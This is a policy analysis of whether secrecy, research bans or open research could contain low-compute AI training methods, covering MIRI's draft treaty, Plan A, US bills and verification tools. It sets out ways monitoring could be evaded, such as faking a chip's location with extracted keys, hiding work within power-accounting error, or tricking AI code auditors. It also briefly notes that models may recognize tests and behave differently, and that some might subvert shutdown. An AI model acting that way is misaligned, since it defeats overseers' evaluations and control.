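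The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, gets the total number of secrecy orders from the patent office. FAS (2017) reported 5,784 orders in force that September, after the office had imposed 132 and lifted 28 in a year. New orders were very rare, given roughly 600,000 patent applications. Thirty-nine of the 132 were "John Doe" orders, which restrict private inventors when the government has no property interest in their work. A year later the total was 5,792, the highest in more than two decades, and it is probably above 6,000 now if the slow growth has continued. FAS also noted that the criteria for choosing inventions were not public. *Article VIII* adds that hundreds of the orders over the decades have covered cryptography.

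Patent secrecy orders affect only people who apply for a patent. An AI company that wants to keep a method secret has no reason to apply, since a patent normally requires publication. A researcher who wants everyone to have the method can post it online first. An American order also does not bind a foreign inventor who has the same idea.

### Silex

The Silex process for enriching uranium with lasers is the best-known case in which the government classified knowledge that a private company had produced. Australian scientists developed it in 1992, according to FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. The United States and Australia signed an agreement in May 2000 to allow its commercial use in America, and both governments classified the technology in June 2001, as the company recounts in *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. The US Department of Energy declared parts of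 it Restricted Data. Secrecy News called this the first such use of the Atomic Energy Act on private information in more than twenty years. The newsletter later described the case as unique, then corrected itself after a Department of Energy official told it of at least one other, which also involved laser enrichment.

No public evidence suggests that another country has copied Silex, although a successful theft might well stay secret too. Conditions for keeping it secret were unusually good. The inventors worked for one company, which wanted American customers and gained more from accepting the rules than from fighting them. Officials easily recognized the danger because the process was meant to enrich uranium. The process was also hard to reproduce. Acton recounts that the owner of an American laser program abandoned it in 1999 after spending 27 years and more than $2 billion. South Korean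 scientists secretly enriched uranium with a different laser method in 2000, but they produced only about a fifth of a gram.

Even a government that stole or rediscovered such a process would have to build a plant. Acton estimates that acquiring a meaningful enrichment capability costs at least a few hundred million dollars, well above Kemp's figure for a small centrifuge plant.

### When a secret lasts

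These cases suggest that secrecy can control a dangerous technology when few people know the secret, the secret is easy to identify, outsiders would need a long time to rediscover it, and some physical barrier would remain after it got out.

| | Silex | A method for training very large AI models | A low-compute advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people know** | Yes: one company and its partners | Partly: often hundreds of staff, who change jobs | Possibly, at first |
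| **Easy to identify** | Yes: it enriches uranium | No: it resembles other gains in efficiency | No, until someone tests what it can train |
| **Slow to rediscover** | Probably | No: usually months | Unknown, but small experiments are cheap |
| **Physical barrier remains** | Yes: a plant and uranium | Yes: thousands of chips | No |

Some arithmetic shows why the number of people matters so much. Suppose n people know a secret, and each has an independent chance p of giving it away in any year. The chance that it survives for t years is

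(1 − p)^(nt)

If each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in any given year, a secret shared by ten people has a 95% chance of lasting five years. With 500 people, the chance is 8%. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and real leaks are not independent, since one angry departure can lead to another. But a method that a whole research department uses every day would stay inside the company for long only if each person's chance of leaking it were extremely low.

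A company or government must also recognize a secret before protecting it. The Atomic Energy Act can define its secrets by subject because few people enrich uranium for anything other than bombs or reactors. A law that made every improvement in AI training efficiency secret from the moment of discovery would cover most of the field. Some of the innovations Barnett examined just made the same calculation faster, and their inventors could hardly have known which dangerous model might later use them. A narrower law could cover only methods that make a dangerous model cheap to train, but someone would have to discover and test such a method before anyone knew that the law applied.

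Even a well-kept secret may not delay other researchers much. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography but told nobody outside the intelligence world. Diffie and Hellman published the same idea in 1976 without knowing of the British work. The British government did not acknowledge that work until 1997, but its secrecy had delayed public knowledge of the idea by only about six years. In AI, rediscovery can take only a few months, as DeepSeek showed.

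If an advance made a dangerous capability possible with little compute, no physical barrier would stop it from spreading, so a single leak or rediscovery would be enough for others to build it. Secrecy could still provide some time to prepare, perhaps a year if only a small team knew the method and nobody else was close to finding it.

### How AI companies guard their methods

Google published the Transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. OpenAI left the model's size, training data, training compute and method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying important generative AI papers by six months. Anthropic credited human researchers with a large jump in the ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model but withheld the details of their advance as "research-sensitive"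 (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*).

Companies have more trouble controlling where their staff go. California courts generally won't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can quit and join a rival the next day. British law allows such agreements if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some of its London staff from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. Trade secret law still forbids departing employees to take company documents. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was building a business in China. Prosecutors could show what he had copied because his uploads had left a record. They would have had much more trouble prosecuting an engineer who had only remembered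 which of the company's experiments worked.

Managers can divide a company's work into compartments. While OpenAI was developing its first reasoning model, according to the *Financial Times*, employees had to check that a colleague had also been admitted to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company also kept some technology on isolated computers. Compartments reduce n in the formula, but they also make it harder for researchers to correct one another, as the Soviet bioweapons institutes found, so a company in a race has reason to use them sparingly.

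Companies keep their methods secret to protect a commercial lead, and they can publish whenever that suits them better, as DeepSeek did with R1. To stop an American company from publishing a dangerous method, Congress would probably have to create a legal category like Restricted Data for AI.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of secretly trying to record conversations. According to *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026), the company had found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. OpenAI then installed a camera, which investigators say filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. They also say he had no authority to use the room and left a bag elsewhere in the building with a second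 recorder and his wallet inside. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites the Justice Department's statement that executives regularly discussed proprietary research in the room.

凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison. A judge had ordered him held as a flight risk, but on November 24 allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the court prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was over. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code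 or customer data.

Whoever planted the recorder was targeting conversations, which computer security doesn't protect. A company can notice someone copying the weights of a leading model because the file is enormous, but an executive might describe the main idea behind a new training method in a few sentences.

### What secrecy hides from overseers

Secrecy that slows a company's rivals also leaves governments and the public knowing less about what the company is doing. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section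 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which readers of the public version alone would have had little reason to suspect.

METR's main assessment, published the same day in November, had a similar problem. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

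METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard even to describe without giving away their content. It did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". That reliance matters because much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might hold its research back. Outsiders would want that analysis to help settle Tadepalli's question of whether chips or labor limit experiments.

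Anthropic's reason is credible, because a document showing which changes had sped up its research would help competitors and could help a covert project. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the text and did neither, although METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback. That review dealt with models' behavior rather than research methods, which suggests that the November redactions were about methods. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction was made for safety or to protect the company's lead.

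In September, before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators' work, and is also the main way companies learn about one another's safety practices, since competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share these in private. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

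Secrecy about compute makes it especially hard to spot advances that need little of it. Until Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026, outsiders typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models required. Officials relying on those estimates would have thought small clusters were further from dangerous capabilities than they were.

Governments have sometimes shared secrets with overseers while keeping them from the public. From 1946 to 1977, a joint committee of Congress supervised the American nuclear program, and the law required officials to keep it fully informed, including about Restricted Data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's unredacted report. Sharing a secret with overseers increases the number of people who might leak it. By the earlier formula, telling twenty inspectors a secret that ten people already know would cut its chance of lasting five years from 95%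 to 86%. That added risk is serious for a method that could put a dangerous model on sixteen chips, but without the inspectors, the government might not learn of the method until someone outside the company had used it.

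## Banning AI research or opening it to everyone

Secrecy can slow the spread of a dangerous training method only after somebody has found one. Two groups have proposed international agreements that would also manage the search for such methods, by opposite means. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, would restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, would have the United States and China make nearly all AI research public, so that each can see what the other is doing and object to it.

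### MIRI's limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Two of the four authors, Aaron Scher and Peter Barnett, also produced the 60× estimate of catch-up progress and the study of how much compute researchers use.

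| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data plans beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek's R1 again, since it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could still use existing models.

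The draft would require any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s to move into a monitored facility, so the sixteen-chip cluster in the earlier calculations is the largest that could stay outside one. MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At the efficiency assumed earlier, its owner could break the reporting rule by passing 10^22 FLOP in about eighteen days, with no inspector in the building, but would need five years to break the outright ban by passing 10^24.

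Better algorithms would undo this arrangement. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after five years a legal run just under 10^24 FLOP would match one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. The clusters inspectors have to find would shrink at the same rate. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would fall from sixteen H100s to a single home computer in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. At 6× a year, it would take two to three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

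Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention might come with little warning. Approaches outside today's machine learning might need far fewer chips from the start. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but propose it because they see no other way to keep the limits on training effective.

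### What Article VIII restricts

The research ban has two versions. The version of *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has five categories and very broad wording, while the November 2025 draft has four and narrower wording.

| Subject | Version on the book's website | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Training methods** | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | Improvements that "significantly" raise general capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute required |
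| **Training without a large data center** | Any decentralized method, and any method optimized for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that someone optimized to evade the thresholds |
| **AI other than machine learning** | All research | No separate category; the same tests apply as for machine learning |
| **Chip manufacture** | Advances in making AI chips or their parts | The same |
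| **Chip design** | Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |

The November draft also exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort the research on the list into two groups, controlled and banned. Scientists could continue controlled research while their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could do, fund, teach or publish banned research. The draft gives no criteria for sorting projects, so the division's early decisions would matter a great deal.

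The division could also redraw the boundaries later, and researchers could ask it to rule on their own projects. In an emergency, the director of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the definition of restricted research, the training thresholds or the cluster limit. This process would be much faster than that of the Additional Protocol, which took six years. But the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either government could let an emergency restriction lapse by withholding its consent.

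### Three test cases

An optimizer is the rule by which a computer adjusts a model's weights during training. Suppose a student invents one that cuts the compute needed by 20%. The website version clearly restricts it, because it improves efficiency. Under the November draft, she would have a good case that 20% is not dramatic. But five such inventions in one year would together cut the compute needed to about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), which equals the yearly progress the draft is supposed to stop. She might also have developed the optimizer for medical scans, under the exemption for applications, and it would probably train a language model just as well.

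A method for training models on gaming cards is easier to classify under the website version, which restricts it by name. That version also seems to cover harmless work, such as improving a phone keyboard's predictions by training across many phones. Under the November draft, classification depends on whether the method would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or whether someone optimized it to evade the thresholds. A teacher who develops such a method so students can train small models at home isn't trying to evade the thresholds. But whether her method would enable superintelligence depends on how far it scales, and finding that out might require the experiment that the treaty forbids.

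Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, is a hard case because most people worried about AI want more of it, yet it can also lead to more efficient models. In 2022 a mostly Stanford group used tests based on an earlier interpretability finding to design H3, an alternative to the Transformer meant to process long texts faster. Suppose a researcher now finds that a third of a model's components do nothing, and that leaving them out makes training cheaper. The website version restricts her discovery whatever her motive, while the November draft restricts it only if the saving is dramatic. The controlled category suits this case well, since she could carry on under supervision. But if officials classified the work as banned, she could publish what she had learned about the model's safety only if she could separate it from the saving. She would also have begun the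 project without knowing that any rule applied to it.

The narrower wording therefore restricts ordinary researchers less, but it also allows much of the slow progress that worries Scher and colleagues. The draft avoids this problem for declared training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP by limiting developers to techniques on an approved list. Using a new optimizer in those runs would be illegal until officials added it to the list, however small the gain. No comparable rule applies to smaller runs, where a researcher would do most of the early testing.

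### Objections to the ban

Scher and colleagues accept that the boundaries are hard to draw, particularly because so many people in private companies already have the relevant knowledge. They would let the Research Controls division interpret the rules and revise them as the field changes. That makes the treaty adaptable, but researchers who could go to prison for breaking a rule need to know what it is before they start work, and each revision would change it.

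The ban on teaching and publishing would also raise free speech problems, at least in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the born-secret rule for nuclear data, the old encryption controls, secret patents and the Asilomar conference. These precedents are weak, since no higher court has ruled on the born-secret rule, encryption spread abroad despite the controls, and the pause before Asilomar was voluntary and brief. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with funding and publication. They reason that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so putting dangerous work outside accepted norms would probably have a large effect.

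The treaty would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would stay in use and that officials could permit specialized training runs, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Developers could therefore train a successor to AlphaFold, but a doctor who uses a general-purpose assistant would have to keep using today's version, perhaps for decades.

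The draft concedes that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and inspect training, and proposes narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. It argues that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far away, or impossible with present methods, would be accepting new surveillance for very little benefit.

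The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models, which has become a bigger practical problem since the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues warn that if those models could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. Models may already be close to that point, since METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance. A government that adopted the treaty now would probably need those additional controls to prevent the permitted models from helping someone carry out the forbidden research.

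### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its alternative, *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. *AI 2040* uses a fictional history to recommend a policy called Plan A, and is not meant as a forecast. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040.

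The two governments begin by finding the world's AI chips and moving them to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can inspect the other side's chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, reports the group's estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Companies then have to open their research, so that everyone can see any design, training code or result that one AI researcher can see, and outsiders can run the same experiments. The main exceptions are customer data and the model weights, which even the companies' own researchers cannot read directly. If one government dislikes what a company is doing, the two discuss it and may agree to stop it.

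Opening AI research to everyone is supposed to replace trust. Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox, contrasts this openness with the present, when companies keep their research secret for competitive reasons. A government that can read its rival's research doesn't have to guess whether the rival is cheating in its declared data centers. A company that must share every discovery immediately has less to gain from racing to make a risky one.

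Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, thinks this would "fundamentally and radically simplify" the governance of AI. She draws on her experience helping to produce a METR report on several companies. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to the risk that models might act against their developers' intentions. They couldn't ask anything as open-ended as how a company trained its models, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. Under Plan A, anyone could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a motive, could expose a violation as it happened.

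Plan A would also depend less on exact definitions. Article VIII has to describe dangerous research before anyone does it, whereas under Plan A critics could examine the student's optimizer or the interpretability result in detail and then argue about it.

Cotra nonetheless calls the plan "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, who would do the kind of work METR does. She doubts that governments would adopt the plan, but there is also a serious question about whether it would work if they did.

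### Why small clusters have to stay harmless

Publishing every new method is safe only if the people who might misuse it lack the chips to do so. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which a company sees a way to build a model that keeps learning on the job from relatively little data. Companies and nonprofits all over the world notice, and a public debate begins. The technique would be enormously valuable, but it would make safety testing before release pointless and would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Covert projects would also have read about the technique before the governments could decide to stop the work.

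The plan's success therefore depends on how fast the compute requirement falls. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP when the deal begins in 2029. Sixteen H100s running for a year supply a five-hundredth of that. The capability will stay out of reach of such a cluster until 2040 only if the requirement falls by no more than about 1.8× a year (roughly the eleventh root of 500). Epoch AI calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that past gains for a cluster of that size were about 2.2× a year, and most other estimates are higher.

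In *Plan A*, AI Futures Project does not expect algorithmic progress to continue at its past rate. It wants governments to hold back that progress and to favor methods that work well only at large scale and so help only the legal projects. It does not know how much a limit on large experiments would slow the search for better methods, and lists this as a question that still needs research. Barnett found that about half of recent training innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which suggests that the effect might be modest.

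If it is, the group's fallback is to limit the total supply of compute, which it thinks would be easier to enforce. It estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Limiting the supply would also address Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A lets countries accumulate huge numbers of chips, which they could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed.

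On December 5, 2026, the day after Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, the LessWrong user backslashN cited Plan A as one of many proposed agreements that the news seemed to weaken. The plan assumes that inspectors will watch every cluster large enough to use the published methods. If leading models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous very soon, or may be dangerous already. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, drew the milder conclusion that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so the pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nobody who wrote the plan had responded under their own name in the first few hours.

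The criticism is fair, but it applies more to hidden government projects than to small groups. If inspectors found 98.5% of the world's chips, they would miss 15,000 of every million. A government that gathered 15,000 H100s in one place could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six months. A small group with 16 H100s would need five centuries to do the same computation without better methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and remain very uncertain.

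### American bills that target traits

Some members of Congress want to ban kinds of AI directly, whatever compute or method a developer uses. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either would be illegal:

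- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

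The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. The sponsors' summary doesn't list these traits, but it says the department would make developers remove dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Traits like these are more useful to a regulator than the definition of superintelligence, because someone can test for them in a model that is not yet catastrophic.

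Reason argued that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use. That is quite plausible under the first definition. Current models outperform most people on written tests in many subjects, and the summary does not specify how broad a range is enough or which humans to compare the models with. MIRI's definition is much narrower, but nobody could safely test whether a model met it.

In the same month, according to Reason, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna had already announced a bill on the subject in September. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw AI that improves itself until the federal government has put safeguards in place, and anyone who broke the ban could face criminal penalties. Common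 Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) presents the temporary ban as part of a wider set of AI regulations.

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and their sponsors will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A ban on self-improvement would also need a careful definition. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, so a broad ban would stop their normal work. If the ban covered only research with no human involvement, companies could easily comply by having an employee approve each step.

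### Before and after a low-compute method

| | While dangerous models still need large clusters | After someone finds a low-compute method |
|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft** | Slows the search and keeps large runs in monitored buildings | Can contain the method if the finder reports it; after a leak, inspectors would have to look for ordinary computers |
| **Plan A** | Lets rivals see and stop dangerous work on large clusters | Warns every government immediately, and gives every covert project the method |
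| **Ban on dangerous traits** | Gives officials grounds to test large developers' models | Makes the resulting model illegal, but officials may not know it exists |
| **Ban on self-improving AI** | Slows the search if AI is doing much of it | Does nothing about a person who follows a known method |

MIRI's draft would have the most effect before such a method exists, provided that most researchers obey it. It would not stop someone determined to continue, since many useful experiments can run on the sixteen chips that the draft leaves unmonitored. But that person would have few colleagues and no new papers to read, which would probably slow the work a great deal.

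It also handles an accidental discovery better. The draft requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting one, and the director could then ban related research within the day. If the finder kept quiet or the method leaked, the remaining tools would be much less useful. The draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Those threats might deter a government with a large hidden data center, but they would do little to deter a few people working undetected in a rented office.

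Plan A offers less protection at that point, because its rules would require the method to be published. But governments and companies would all know what they had to defend against, instead of learning about it from an attack. The two governments could agree to make an exception for such a discovery and keep it secret between them. Both would then have a method that worked on hardware neither could monitor, and each would have to trust the other not to use it.

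## Detecting a violation that needs few chips

A government that joins MIRI's treaty or Plan A gives up something valuable, and it will want evidence that its rivals have done the same. MIRI describes the task as finding out where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. Most of the proposed tools assume that a violator needs a large data center. The UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states this assumption in its first argument for monitoring hardware, which is that compute is necessary and that reliance on it will grow. The assumption would fail after a low-compute advance, because inspectors would then have to find sixteen chips in a rented office.

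### Six layers for large clusters

The most detailed design, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months do 500 chip-years of work. The sixteen-chip cluster does 16 chip-years of work in a year, or about 3% as much.

Inspectors would have to check four things: that declared work happened as the owner described it, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. A violator has to get past only one check and will choose the easiest, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four.

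| Layer | What it reads | Thousands of chips | Sixteen hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features inside chips** | Signed records of what each chip ran | Potentially very precise | Useful only if these chips have the features |
| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips | Can expose work that doesn't match the owner's account | No signal, since nobody has attached a tap |
| **Analog sensors** | Power use, heat and similar measurements | Can expose a large amount of unexplained work | No signal, since nobody has attached a sensor |
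| **Whistleblowers** | Reports from staff | Hundreds of people could come forward | Perhaps five people could |
| **Interviews** | Slips and contradictions | Many accounts have to agree | Few accounts have to agree, and interviewers must first find the people |
| **National intelligence** | Messages, payments, informants | Many people and purchases to trace | Few of either |

### Looking for the chips

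*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. Very few factories make advanced chips. Data centers are hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several of them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would track each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored building.

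Supply records remain more useful than most hardware tools after a low-compute advance, because a chip can be recorded when it leaves the factory, whatever the size of the cluster it later joins. But the records would have to miss very few chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, so sixteen are roughly one in 100,000 of that year's production. Under the draft, governments need only make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100, and they do not have to register every chip. The records would also miss chips sold before tracking began. If the computing power needed fell so far that home computers were enough, chip records would be of little use.

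A location check also works on individual chips. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometers away, and several servers can narrow down its position. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Even a genuine reply shows only where the chip is, and after a low-compute advance, a chip in an ordinary office could be used for anything from editing video to training a dangerous model.

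Smaller clusters are harder to find from outside. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. Smaller clusters' electricity use is also less conspicuous. Two servers with eight H100s each draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, less than many roadside chargers for electric cars. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

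### Watching the chips that inspectors know about

Chips can record their own work. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which can sign a certificate for each job. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most precise evidence of any layer, but they don't trust current chips to do it. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security features made by Intel and AMD. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

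Chips with reliable on-chip monitoring would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the monitoring, and another four years to get it into enough chips. If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, it will drop by a factor of about 19,000 even on the faster schedule of five and a half years.

Equipment attached from outside would be easier to add to existing chips. Sensors could measure how much power a data center uses, and inspectors could check whether the declared jobs account for all of it. They could also rerun random parts of a job on a computer that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. This accounting has the same weakness as that of a large plutonium plant, where even a small percentage error can hide a significant amount. With a measurement error of just 1%, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 1,000, or more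 than sixty sixteen-chip clusters. A violator with access to a declared data center might therefore not need secret chips.

Another proposal fails for a similar reason. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently combine for a large training run. A low-compute method that needs 16 chips would fit inside one group.

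Inspectors could instead read the training code. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks this would be especially valuable because someone who developed a forbidden method on a small hidden cluster would normally need a large monitored one to get the full benefit. Inspectors would see the unfamiliar method when that person submitted the code. But if the method needs little compute, the developer can do the final run on the hidden cluster without submitting any code.

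Physical inspection would still work if inspectors knew where to look. They could count the chips, examine the files and question whoever was there. The draft treaty allows up to twenty "challenge inspections" of suspected sites per country each year, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the Executive Council's unanimous consent, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't give the accused country this veto.

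*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a workable verification scheme for data centers could combine special monitoring hardware with a jointly verified computing site. That is reasonable for data centers whose owners cooperate, but for a few undeclared chips, the people using them are a better source of evidence.

### Interviews, auditors and informants

Article IX of the draft treaty sets out how governments would check compliance with the research ban. Each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers working on subjects close to the banned ones, explain the rules to them and punish violations. International checks could include interviews, monitoring of researchers' employment, and auditors from the United States and China working inside high-risk organizations.

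The agency would need to know whom to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing the technical staff twice a year would take 10,000 interviews, which is feasible. Interviewing the conference attendees as often would take 140,000. As long as training a dangerous model takes rare skill, the list of 5,000 covers most of the people who could do it. Once someone has published a low-compute method, a competent engineer who was never on the list may be able to follow it.

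Interviews have another weakness when the violator is a government. American and Chinese officials would conduct them, but the researcher's home government could have an observer in the room to prevent misconduct. The observer might protect an innocent scientist from a hostile interrogator, but in a covert state project, the observer would work for the government the scientist might want to expose.

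An embedded auditor can see a great deal, but only inside organizations that have declared themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An auditor at an AI company would have a harder job, because a forbidden experiment can look much like permitted work. Scher suggests having AI systems read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, which would also keep trade secrets from foreign inspectors. Someone would still have to prove that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it.

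Inspectors could also test finished models. If models keep improving when compute and research are supposed to be frozen, someone is probably breaking the rules. Testing works no matter how few chips the developer used, but only if the developer releases the model or lets inspectors test it. Some models also recognize tests and may behave differently during them.

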